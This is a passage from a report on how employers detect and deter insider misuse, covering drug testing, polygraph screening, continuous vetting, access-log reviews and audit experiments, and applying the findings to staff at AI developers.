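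The rest of the gap comes from lower rates within each group, and the pre-access test must explain some of that. Plants have to deny access for at least 14 days after a first positive result, for five years after a second, and permanently after a third or after an attempt to cheat. The people in the random testing pool have therefore already been screened. Deterrence may explain some of the remaining difference, but these figures can't show how much.

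The pre-access rate probably also understates drug use among applicants, who know when they will be tested and can prepare. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023) reports that 67 to 78 per cent of the cheating attempts that plants identified each year from 2017 to 2022 occurred in pre-access testing.

In the wider American workforce, the positive rate can instead be higher in random tests than in pre-employment tests. In 2024, 1.13 per cent of random tests were positive for fentanyl, compared with 0.14 per cent of pre-employment tests, according to EHS Today's *Fentanyl Positivity Is 7 Times Higher in Random Tests vs. Pre-Employment Screening* (2025). Some workers may have started using the drug after they were hired, but employers that test at random may also have different kinds of staff from those that test only applicants. This gap therefore doesn't show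 that random testing encourages drug use, just as the nuclear figures don't show that it prevents most of it.

The overall positivity rate can easily mislead when the mix of tests changes. In 1994, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission halved the random testing rate from 100 to 50 per cent of the workforce. Figures in its *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 2000* show that the positivity rate across all tests then rose from 0.62 to 0.84 per cent. About three fifths of that rise occurred because random tests, which are rarely positive, made up a smaller share of the total.

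The positivity rate for random tests alone also rose, from 0.23 to 0.28 per cent, as expected if rarer tests deter less. But the rate for pre-access tests rose in the same year, from 1.04 to 1.22 per cent, although applicants still had to take a test. That is a 17 per cent increase, compared with 22 per cent for random tests. Most of the rise in the random-test rate may therefore reflect greater drug use in general, or changes in the workforce, rather than weaker deterrence.

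A similar distortion could soon appear. In June 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting the annual random testing rate from 50 to 25 per cent for most plant employees, because they test positive much less often than contractors. Reactor operators, security staff and some others would stay at 50 per cent. At 2015 positivity rates, halving the number of tests on employees would raise the overall share of random tests that come back positive from 0.36 to about 0.44 per cent, even if nobody's behaviour changed.

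Aviation regulators also use positivity to decide how much testing to require. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Random Drug and Alcohol Testing Percentage Rates of Covered Aviation Employees* explains that the minimum random drug testing rate can stay at 25 per cent while positivity is below 1 per cent. Positivity was 0.881 per cent in 2023, so the minimum stayed at 25 per cent for 2025. NBAA (2024), a business aviation association, took the decision as a sign of "a high level of adherence" among employees.

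A low rate of positive drug tests is a poor guide to how much testing is necessary. Employers could probably test less without much harm if the rate is low because they hire people who don't use drugs, but if fear of the tests is keeping it low, drug use could rise again. An AI developer whose log reviews have found no misuse for several years would face the same uncertainty when deciding whether to cut the reviews.

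### Who gets hired

Checks can also change which applicants an employer is willing to hire. Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared American states that changed their drug-testing laws at different times and in different ways. Laws that encouraged testing raised black employment in industries that test by 7 to 30 per cent, and raised black workers' relative wages by 1.4 to 13 per cent. The changes were largest for low-skilled black men. Wozniak also suggests that, without testing, employers hired white women in place of black applicants.

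The likely explanation is that some employers wrongly assumed that black applicants were more likely to use drugs, and a test let applicants prove otherwise. *The Results Are In* (Chicago Policy Review, 2013) cites a national survey in which 12 per cent of African Americans and 13 per cent of white people reported drug use. A testing programme can therefore considerably change who is in a workforce without giving much reason to expect its drug use to change. The composition part of the formula depends on whether joiners are less likely to offend than the people they replace, and a change in race, age or nationality doesn't show that they are.

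The laws also seem to have moved workers between employers more than they created jobs. In an interview for Mic's *New Study Finds Unlikely Beneficiaries of Drug Testing*, Wozniak said that the overall employment rate of black men didn't change in states that encouraged testing, but that black men moved from worse jobs to better ones.

An AI developer that trusted its checks might similarly become more willing to hire foreign researchers whom it would otherwise have rejected out of general suspicion. This would work only if the checks were about equally accurate for everyone. Urine tests come fairly close to that standard, but background investigations don't, because careers abroad are hard to verify. More rescreening could therefore make the company's hiring less fair.

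### When the employer can ignore the difference

An employer might reply that it doesn't matter why misuse fell. A restaurant owner saves the same money whether a thief reforms or goes to work for a competitor. This is reasonable when the harm falls mainly on the employer, the replacements are more honest, and the people who leave can do no further damage. Private use of an unreleased model at the company's expense would often meet these conditions.

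Stealing weights or sabotaging a model is different, because either may harm the public, whichever developer employs the offender. Suppose two developers each have the 1,000 staff in the earlier example, and only one introduces checks. Forty of its high-risk staff move to the other developer, and 40 low-risk staff move the other way. The positivity rate falls to 1.19 per cent at the developer with checks, but the rate of misuse rises to 2.71 per cent at the other. Together, they can still expect 39 offenders a year, as before. The outcome could be worse if the other developer has weaker security or a more dangerous model.

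This kind of selection also can't work for every developer at once. If all of them introduced equally strict checks, high-risk staff would have no laxer developer to move to, and would have to stop misusing their access, leave the industry or risk being caught. Deterrence, however, can reduce misuse at every company at the same time. A fall in misuse that comes from turnover should therefore matter less to governments and researchers concerned with the whole industry than to an individual employer.

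The employer has its own reasons to care whether misuse fell because of deterrence or because of a change in who works there. Gains from selective hiring may not last if the company has to double its staff in a year and becomes less choosy. People who leave also take their knowledge with them, and a thief may find an insight about how to train a model as useful outside the company as inside it.

The nuclear industry makes it harder for risky staff to move to another facility. Denial of access applies to licensed nuclear facilities in general, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rules on applicants' disclosures, their employment history and inquiries about them before they get access. AI developers have no publicly known equivalent. A shared register of people who had misused their access could fill the gap, but a hostile manager could use it to blacklist a critic, and a mistaken finding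 could end someone's career in the industry. The register would need to be limited to serious, confirmed cases, with a right of appeal. Even then, it would miss people who left before anyone caught them. Pierce and colleagues suspected that the thieves who left the restaurants were looking for places where it was easier to steal, but had no data on where they went.

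## What rechecks and access logs catch

A check can also reduce misuse without deterring anyone, by exposing offenders who then lose their access. This works only if the check finds a reasonable share of offenders in time, without flagging more innocent people than anyone can investigate. Polygraphs and background reinvestigations look for signs that a person is untrustworthy, while access-log reviews look for the misuse itself.

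### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of the science for the US Department of Energy, gives an example that shows how hard it is to find rare offenders. In the example, an agency gives polygraph tests to 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. The test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. The Council thought that real polygraph screening would be less accurate than this.

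The agency has to decide how strong the signs of deception must be before someone fails. The threshold can be lenient, so that weak signs are enough, or strict, so that only strong signs count.

| Threshold | People who fail | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,606 | 8 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 41 | 2 | 8 | 4.9% |

The last column follows from three numbers. Let b be the base rate, s the chance that a guilty person fails, and f the chance that an innocent person fails. Then the share of flagged people who are guilty is

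(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

At the lenient threshold, b is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is about 0.16. The top of the fraction is 0.0008 and the bottom is about 0.1606, so about one flagged person in 200 is a spy. The strict threshold raises this to about one in 20 but misses eight of the ten spies.

The strict test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an agency that trusted everyone without testing them would classify 99.9 per cent correctly. Passing the strict test only slightly lowers the likelihood that an employee is a spy, from 0.1 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

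An agency that fired everyone who failed at the lenient threshold would lose 16 per cent of its loyal staff. If it instead spent 20 hours investigating each person who failed, it would need about 4,000 hours for every spy it found, even if the investigators never made a mistake. The strict threshold would reduce this to 410 hours per spy, but most of the spies would keep their jobs.

The same test would do much better against common misuse. Suppose 8 per cent of the 10,000 employees were privately using an unreleased AI model, and the test detected this as well as it detects spying. About 30 per cent of the people flagged at the lenient threshold would be guilty, and about 82 per cent at the strict one. A company therefore can't assume that a check that is good at finding side businesses will be useful for finding spies.

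Doctors often deal with this problem by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. If a second check caught 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of innocent people, it would flag about 22 of the 1,606 people who failed the lenient polygraph, and six of those would be spies. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a spy who has prepared for one may well have prepared for both. The National Research Council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph and found no serious research on combining it with other kinds of screening.

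The evidence for the polygraph's accuracy is also poor. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. In those studies, the tests distinguished lies from truth much better than chance, at least among people not trained to beat them. Security screening is harder because the examiner must ask general questions, such as whether somebody has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee who once said too much at a conference may not know the true answer.

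Few AI developers could use polygraphs anyway, because federal law bans most private employers from using lie detectors on their staff. Government agencies are exempt. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that, before the ban, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered at work after wrongly failing a test. The arithmetic still applies to any check developers use to find rare offenders, including a background investigation or an algorithm that scores employees for risk.

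### The weapons laboratories

The Department of Energy began screening staff by polygraph in March 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from its laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, the department started with about 800 people in high-risk programmes. Later that year, Congress told it to cover 13,000. The energy secretary, Bill Richardson, argued that testing 800 was enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the next year.

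Some of the weapons laboratories' staff, who included leading scientists, protested that polygraph testing was not scientifically valid and criticised the department's programme in particular. The 2003 review largely supported them, concluding that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees. It also warned that security organisations could lose highly skilled people who wrongly failed a test or feared they would.

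In October 2006, the department stopped screening people without a specific cause, except for some chosen at random. It would still test people involved in a specific incident, staff whose work with another agency required it, and anyone whose counterintelligence review had raised concerns, such as an unreported relationship with a foreign organisation. Officials couldn't take away someone's access solely because of the result. The department estimated that the number of people subject to testing fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

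At the lenient threshold in the council's example, about 3,200 of 20,000 loyal employees would wrongly fail, compared with about 400 if only 2,500 were tested. Testing for cause also raises the share of spies among those tested. If one in 50 of the people investigators referred for testing were a spy, about 9 per cent of those who failed would be guilty, instead of 0.5 per cent. Random testing doesn't raise that share, so the case for it depends almost entirely on deterrence.

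The council accepted that polygraphs might deter misconduct and prompt confessions, because these effects depend on people believing the test works, not on how accurate it is. Relying on that belief is awkward for a security programme, because publishing honest accuracy figures would weaken it. Believing in the test can also lead managers to relax other precautions.

### Spies who kept their clearances

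Reinvestigations have a poor record of identifying active spies. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), written for a Defense Department research centre, analyses 150 publicly known cases. In at least six, the person obtained or kept a security clearance while already spying. James Hall, an army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations during seven years of selling secrets, despite living lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from. Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant, passed a reinvestigation three years after he began spying, although he had unexplained wealth and often worked late alone in the vault that held classified documents.

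The figure of six out of 150 doesn't show how often reinvestigations fail, because many of the others may never have faced one while they were spying. The authorities stopped about a quarter of the 150 before they could pass on anything, and only about a fifth of the cases lasted five years or more. If reinvestigations happen every five years, someone who spies for two years has only a 40 per cent chance of facing one in that time. The sample also leaves out spies who haven't been caught and those whose cases remain secret.

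One of the cases suggests that a reinvestigation can end a spy's access without uncovering the espionage. David Boone, an army cryptanalyst, volunteered to spy for the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, investigators noticed his debts and revoked his access, and he resigned in 1991. Nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. This reinvestigation would be a failure if measured by the number of spies detected, but it ended his access to secrets several years before his arrest. Similarly, an AI developer might move an indebted engineer away from the model weights without learning that the engineer planned to sell them.

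Thomas Cavanagh's case is more worrying. He was an engineer at the defence contractor Northrop with access to documents on stealth technology. In 1984 his marriage had failed, his debts were growing and his five-year reinvestigation was approaching. He feared that investigators would discover the debts and that he would lose his clearance and his job, so he tried to raise money by selling secrets to the Soviets. The FBI intercepted him. This is only one case, but it suggests that rescreening will be safer if staff can admit to debts and get help without automatically losing their jobs.

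About 80 per cent of the known spies showed at least one sign that official guidelines treat as a security concern. Some 44 per cent had foreign attachments, 39 per cent had debts that made them willing to sell information, and 27 per cent had a drinking problem. But these signs are poor predictors of espionage. In a workforce of ten spies and 9,990 loyal employees, if eight of the spies and a tenth of the loyal employees showed a sign, fewer than 1 per cent of the people showing one would be spies. Herbig and Wiskoff also say that such behaviour doesn't predict espionage, though it can be a reason to doubt somebody's judgement.

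Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, spied for Moscow for nine years from 1985, and at least ten people who had secretly helped the CIA and FBI died as a result. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*. He said his wife's family wealth explained his expensive lifestyle, and nobody seems to have checked this claim for some time.

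Human error also contributed to the failure to catch Ames. Deseret News' *Warnings on Ames Ignored, Report Says* describes a draft official report that criticised the CIA's examiners for passing him on the polygraph despite indications that he had lied about his finances. When the CIA and FBI began a joint investigation in 1991, Ames was at the top of a list of 29 employees under scrutiny, but investigators didn't ask for financial records for ten months (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Google's investigators made a similar mistake when they initially accepted Linwei Ding's explanation for an upload without searching his past activity.

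### The move to continuous vetting

Herbig and Wiskoff, like Martin and Mercer, found that most known offenders had joined without bad intentions, so they argued that the government should spend more on monitoring people after clearing them. Under the old system, the Department of Defense reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. Problems could develop in between, and some people with serious problems left before their reinvestigation began.

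Under continuous vetting, software regularly checks criminal, financial and other records and alerts officials to anything new, and an investigator follows up if necessary. In 2021 the head of DCSA, the agency that does most federal background investigations, described one case in Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. The system had produced an alert about an arrest warrant for attempted murder over an incident the day before. The person's next reinvestigation was five and a half years away.

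DCSA ended nearly all periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026. Contractors' staff must still update a questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026), so the government still relies on periodic self-reporting for information that doesn't appear in any database.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the second half of 2025 gives the latest official estimate of the benefit. DCSA estimates that continuous vetting reveals problems an average of three years earlier for people in high-risk positions, including those with Top Secret clearances, and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk positions.

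These estimates look slightly high. If a problem arises at a random moment and reinvestigations happen on time, the average wait is two and a half years under a five-year interval and five years under a ten-year one. The real waits may have been longer because reinvestigations started late and took months to finish. An AI developer following the draft SL5 standard would gain much less time, because it would already rescreen staff in its most sensitive roles every 13 months.

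Continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, so a developer with 1,000 people enrolled would receive about 45 a year. Most would presumably concern real arrests or debts, so they wouldn't be false alarms in the ordinary sense. But if the developer is mainly worried about a single spy among the 1,000, at least 44 of the 45 alerts will usually be about other people.

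Someone also has to deal with each alert. The number of alerts waiting for an investigator to resolve them rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. In its main report for the same quarter, the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. If an alert waits six months, officials lose much of the benefit of receiving it early.

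The official figures count alerts, so they don't show whether continuous vetting reduces serious misconduct. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2017 that officials hadn't determined how they would measure the programme's performance. It has since found that 86 per cent of the data agencies submitted on how long vetting takes was inaccurate. That is a reason to treat official vetting statistics with some caution, though it doesn't directly undermine the figures on alerts.

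Financial records may also be getting less useful for finding spies. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, found that money was a motive for 28 per cent of the offenders who began after 1990, compared with 45 per cent of those who began in the 1980s. About two thirds of the recent group received no payment, so they had no sudden wealth to notice. A growing share had no security clearance, so a system designed for people with clearances would not cover them. An AI developer could leave a similar gap if it vetted its own engineers but not the contractors who can reach the same files.

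### An email to hospital staff

Hospitals have a problem much like that of an AI company whose staff can open users' conversations. Employees need quick access to medical records, and some use it to look up relatives, colleagues or neighbours. In *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022) tested what happens when a hospital emails employees to say it has noticed their unauthorised access.

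Between January and July 2018, monitoring software at a large academic medical center flagged 444 employees who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. The hospital emailed 219 of them the night they were flagged, telling them that they had opened a record without a known work-related reason and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. The hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

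| | Warned that night | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat violations | 4 | 326 |

This is a very large effect, and neither removal nor selection easily explains it, because nobody lost their access and the software had already caught everyone in both groups. The assignment is slightly unclear, because the paper calls the trial nonrandomised but also says that the hospital randomly selected the employees who got the email. Still, somewhat uneven selection would be unlikely to produce a difference between 2 and 40 per cent on its own.

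It is less clear why the email worked. It may have deterred some employees who hadn't realised that someone was watching, and informed others who hadn't understood that looking up a relative broke the rules. Better training would have been enough for the second group. Of the 326 repeat violations in the group that got no email, 313 involved the same patient as before, so the email mainly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened.

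The trial couldn't measure how many first offences monitoring prevents, because everyone in it had already committed one. The people most easily deterred by monitoring were presumably not in the sample, because they had never opened a forbidden record. The participants had opened one despite any monitoring they knew about, so they may have been harder to deter than their colleagues, or less aware of the system. Of those who received no warning, 60 per cent didn't offend again during the trial. A hospital that emailed a warning to everybody, with no comparison group, could easily have credited the email for people who would have stopped without it.

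The study also has a conflict of interest. One of its three researchers, Nick Culbertson, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, according to Protenus' *JAMA Open Network Article*. The company sells software that monitors access to patient records. The difference between the groups is too large to dismiss for this reason, but an independent replication would be valuable.

*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed employees at a medical centre in Taiwan, not just past offenders, about monitoring, punishment and whether they intended to follow the rules. The more closely employees thought the hospital was monitoring them, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to comply. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a convenience sample at one centre and measures intentions rather than behaviour, but it doesn't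 support the idea that more monitoring always makes punishment a better deterrent.

An AI developer could promptly warn anyone who opens a user's conversation without an apparent reason. This would cost little and might well stop most of them from doing it again. The company would need a record of who has a reason, something like a hospital's list of which staff are treating which patient. For example, it could require a support engineer to enter a ticket number before opening a conversation, and have software check that the ticket concerns that customer. Warnings are much less suitable for theft of model weights, because there may be no second offence to prevent.

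### Twelve cases at the NSA

The closest public parallel to an AI company's staff spying on users comes from the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's inspector general described 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003 in which people had deliberately misused its surveillance systems. Two more investigations were still open.

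Most of the cases were personal. One employee monitored a girlfriend's phone for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials. Another suspected her husband of being unfaithful and entered a foreign number she had found in his phone, and the system recorded his calls. On his first day with access, a member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to an ex-girlfriend.

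| How the case came to light | Cases | Time from the misuse to its discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Review of access logs | 4 | Four days in one case, within the same calendar year in the others |
| Before, during or after a polygraph | 3 | Seven years, about two years, and one unstated |
| The person reported it in another setting | 2 | Within the same calendar year |
| A tip from a colleague | 1 | About five years after the misuse began |
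| The surveillance directorate's oversight office | 1 | About a year or less after it began |
| Not stated | 1 | Not stated |

Log reviews found the most cases, generally quickly, while the polygraph cases took much longer. One employee looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 and admitted it in 2011, shortly before a reinvestigation polygraph. Another confessed during a polygraph and interview before retiring. In both cases, the useful information came from what the person said rather than the polygraph readings. Such confessions are most likely from people ashamed of a minor offence and least likely from trained spies.

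The case that began with a tip shows that misuse can go unnoticed in a log for years. From about 1998 to 2003, an employee monitored nine phone numbers belonging to foreign women and listened to their calls. He came under investigation only because a woman with whom he was having a sexual relationship told another government employee that she suspected he was listening to her calls. Chatbot users would rarely be able to raise such an alarm, because they don't know the people who might be reading their conversations.

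Twelve cases in more than ten years is very few for such a large agency. It could mean that staff seldom misused the systems or that reviews seldom caught them. The letter doesn't give the number of searches that auditors examined, which would help to tell which is true. Given the seven-year delay in one case, there were probably others that nobody admitted. The count also excludes theft. Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, isn't among the 12, presumably because the inspector general was answering a question about the misuse of surveillance powers.

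Most of the 12 people lost their access after their misuse was discovered, though not always through dismissal. Seven resigned or retired before any disciplinary decision took effect. Two civilian employees received reprimands, one with a ten-day suspension, and the letter doesn't mention either losing access.

### False alarms and delay

The arithmetic that makes polygraphs so unreliable also applies to log reviews. Suppose 1,000 employees each send 100 requests a day to an unreleased model, and monitoring software wrongly flags one innocent request in 10,000. It will raise ten false alarms every working day, or 50 a week. If there is one act of serious misuse a week and the software always catches it, about 2 per cent of its alerts will be genuine.

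But a log alert is far easier to resolve than a failed polygraph. A reviewer can read the request, look at the employee's assigned work and ask for an explanation, while a polygraph examiner has only bodily reactions, which fear or anxiety could also have caused. The number of false alarms also depends on how clear the rule is. The hospital's software could check whether an employee was treating the patient, and the hospital later confirmed that every unauthorised access in its trial was a genuine violation. There is no such simple test for safety researchers' requests to a helpful-only model.

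A background check can usually verify an arrest or an unpaid debt easily, but neither is enough to tell whether the person will misuse an AI system. The company therefore has to predict the behavior of somebody who may have done nothing wrong at work.

A log review can't find misuse until it has happened, though it may catch preparations such as unusual searches. Of the two kinds of check, only a background check could prevent a single, irreversible theft before any suspicious activity appears on the company's systems. But background checks have the weaker record of distinguishing future offenders from everyone else.

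### Which insiders each check reaches

Log reviews work best against opportunists. Someone who reads an acquaintance's conversations or runs a side business on an unreleased model may have a clean criminal record and good credit, so rescreening will probably find nothing, but the misuse is likely to appear in the logs repeatedly. Most of the NSA cases and all of those in the hospital trial resembled the first example, snooping. The restaurant study supports the same conclusion for petty theft.

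It is harder to say which check would catch aggrieved employees. About a quarter of the known American spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a bereavement, in the months before they tried to spy, and some had grievances about work. A commercial background report wouldn't show most of this, but colleagues might notice it. Michael Allen, a civilian clerk for the US Navy in the Philippines, was photocopying far too much and boasting about his contacts with foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators then filmed him hiding classified documents in his clothes.

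Background checks are least useful against ideologues with clean records and foreign agents who have prepared for the checks. The successes of Hall, Conrad and Ames suggest that neither a reinvestigation nor a polygraph is a reliable defence against a competent spy. Access logs are more likely to catch such people because they don't depend on what somebody admits or how they appear, but the spy has to use a system that keeps records, and a reviewer has to recognise what the spy is doing.

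Both kinds of check largely stop when somebody leaves. Several of the American spies continued or began spying after leaving the job that had given them access, sometimes relying on memory. Herbig and Wiskoff suggested that the government could keep checking former employees' finances and travel for a time, with their permission. An AI developer could ask for similar checks in its contracts with its most trusted staff, but they would be hard to enforce.

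## Where misuse moves when one route is checked

A company that counts only the misuse its checks find can't tell whether misuse has moved to unchecked routes (displacement) or fallen there too (a spillover benefit). Most evidence on both effects comes from audits, customs and policing.

### When people switch

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five things offenders can change when one opportunity closes: the time, the place, the target, the method and the type of offence. The closest equivalents at an AI developer are below.

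| What changes | Example | When it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Method | An insider gets the same information by other means | The insider already knows another way |
| Time | Private use of a model stops before a review and resumes afterwards | The dates are predictable and the misuse can wait |
| System | Snooping moves to a system with fewer records | The same person has access to both |
| Person | An outside group that relied on an employee recruits a contractor | Somebody is organising the misuse |
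| Employer | A would-be thief takes a job at another developer | The other developer checks less |

When a new offender takes over from an old one, Guerette calls it replacement and not displacement, but the company suffers the same harm.

People switch to another route only if they still have a motive after the check is introduced and the other route takes little extra effort. Suppose the earlier engineer with a $5,000 side business has a 10 per cent chance of being caught on a checked system, for an expected loss of $20,000, and a 1 per cent chance on another system, for an expected loss of $2,000. If moving to the other system would take $1,000 worth of extra effort, the total is $3,000, which is less than $5,000, so the engineer moves. If it would take $4,000 worth, the total is $6,000 and the engineer gives up the business.

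Guerette expects people who offend for money or to feed an addiction to switch to another place or method more readily than opportunists. People who act out of anger tend to stop once the situation changes. Most offenders stay close to the places and methods they know, so a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket if the local one hires guards. Guerette concedes that researchers haven't tested much of this theory.

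### Relatives on the payroll

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, each about to build a road, typically with a grant of about $8,800. Officials could steal by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid. A village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a central government audit. Before building began, Olken told some villages, chosen at random, that an audit was certain.

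Engineers dug samples from the finished roads, and surveyors checked local prices and wages, to measure theft independently. About 27.7 per cent of reported spending was missing in ordinary villages, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages that expected an audit. The estimated fall ranged from 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the version of the analysis.

The auditors examined the accounts and the roads, but not who had worked on the roads. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in others, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These differences are large, given that only 30 per cent of the households surveyed had anyone working on the project.

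Officials may have been giving their families jobs in place of stolen money, or they might have feared an audit and hired relatives because they seemed less likely to do bad work. Olken found some support for the first explanation, though he calls the evidence "by no means definitive". Officials' relatives were more likely than similar people to get the better-paid skilled jobs, and villagers with many social ties, who should also have been easy to trust, gained nothing from the audits.

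Even if the jobs replaced theft, they probably did less harm, since a relative on the payroll may still do the work. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises such experiments, says nepotism is harder for an audit to detect. But Olken's auditors didn't look for nepotism, so the experiment can't show how hard it would have been to find.

Olken also tested inviting villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wage spending fell by about half, from 37 to 18 per cent, but missing materials spending hardly changed. Workers had a personal reason to ask about wages and much less reason to check gravel deliveries. Materials made up most of the cost, so the overall effect was small.

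### A loophole in Philippine customs

Misuse that moves to an unchecked route can cancel out the benefit of a check. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) studied a customs reform in the Philippines, where inspectors examined goods from nine Asian countries before shipping. At first they ignored shipments declared at less than $5,000, and many importers took advantage of this. In 1990 the government lowered the threshold to $500. Imports from other countries didn't need inspection, so they suggest what would have happened without the change.

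Compared with imports from those other countries, the share of goods arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points. But the share going to export processing zones, which were exempt from both duty and inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang found no clear change in total avoidance. The government lost an estimated net $36.8 million on the reform over 15 months, because it paid for many more inspections and lost duty on goods that moved to the zones.

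Some firms may have moved into the zones legally, so not all of this displacement was necessarily crime. The data left out smuggling that bypassed customs, so the true displacement could have been larger than measured.

Yang's model explains why importers might switch, and why a crackdown can even increase avoidance. Each method has a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company, and a variable cost that grows with the amount avoided. If an importer owes duty V and avoids a share s of it, the gain is

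V × s − c × s² − F

where F is the fixed cost and c determines how quickly the variable cost grows. The importer does best by avoiding a share V/(2c), which brings a gain of V²/(4c) − F.

Suppose an importer owes $10,000. The usual method has no fixed cost and a c of $10,000, so the importer avoids half the duty and gains $2,500. Another method has a fixed cost of $2,000 and a c of $8,000, and would gain the importer $1,125. The government then cracks down on the usual method, which raises its c to $25,000 and cuts the gain to $1,000. The importer switches to the other method and avoids 62.5 per cent of the duty instead of 50 per cent. A smaller importer who owes $6,000 would lose money by switching, so they would keep the usual method and cut the share avoided from 30 to 12 per cent.

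The Philippine data fit this prediction, because displacement was greater for products with higher tariffs and larger import volumes. An engineer with a side business is like the small importer, who gains too little to justify the cost of a new route. A foreign intelligence agency that wants a model's weights has far more to gain and has the money to try another route. Displacement may therefore be greater for the misuse that developers fear most than for petty misuse.

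### Punished for mistakes, late with the coins

Monitoring can also make people behave worse in ways that bring them no obvious gain. Belot and Schröder (2013), in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, paid 91 students €20 to take home four boxes of euro coins, identify each coin and return the boxes at an agreed time the next day. The researchers didn't check one group's work, but told the other two groups that they would check one box. A student in the lenient group would lose €1 for making more than ten mistakes in that box, while a student in the strict group would lose €15 for making more than two.

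Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to return the coins late than students in the unmonitored group. Average mistakes were lower only in the strict group, at 6.9 compared with 10.2 without monitoring, but individual results varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. Three students in each group stole coins, mostly rare ones worth extra to collectors.

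Belot and Schröder think the monitored students were retaliating against distrust. Lateness was about as common with the €1 penalty as with the €15 one, and students who had spent longer on the coins weren't noticeably later. Another possible cause is that monitored students were annoyed at having to come back on a different day to collect part of their pay.

The late students weren't seeking the same benefit by another route, so this isn't displacement in the usual sense. Their lateness suggests that people express resentment in the ways least likely to hurt themselves. At an AI developer, that might mean replying slowly to the security team or taking less care over routine precautions. The experiment found no sign that monitoring provokes theft, but only nine people stole, so it could have missed a moderate increase.

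### Drugs outside the test

Drug tests detect only a fixed list of substances, so users can switch to one that isn't on it. In the early 2010s, the US armed forces found that some personnel were using new synthetic drugs that routine tests didn't cover, and later added these drugs to the list. This is consistent with displacement, but civilians were taking up similar drugs at the time, so testing may have caused only part of the change.

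Some people similarly moved from alcohol to marijuana when American states raised the drinking age, but the effect was small, according to a study by the economists John DiNardo and Thomas Lemieux that Yang cites. There was also no sign of widespread switching in the 36-school trial of random drug testing, where other measures of substance use didn't rise at the testing schools.

### How often crime moves

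Researchers who look for displacement in crime prevention studies usually don't find it. Guerette and the criminologist Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Together, the evaluations included 572 tests for displacement or a spillover benefit.

| What might have changed | Times researchers looked | Found displacement | Found a spillover benefit |
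|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, spillover benefits were about as common as displacement, largely because of the results for place. Without those, researchers found displacement 28 per cent of the time and spillover benefits 17 per cent of the time. It isn't obvious which row best describes a move from one computer system to another, so an AI developer shouldn't rely on the overall average.

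The figures are also fairly rough, because a slight shift counts as much as a large one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or a spillover benefit. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime the project prevented. On average, less crime moved than was prevented, so the projects were still worthwhile.

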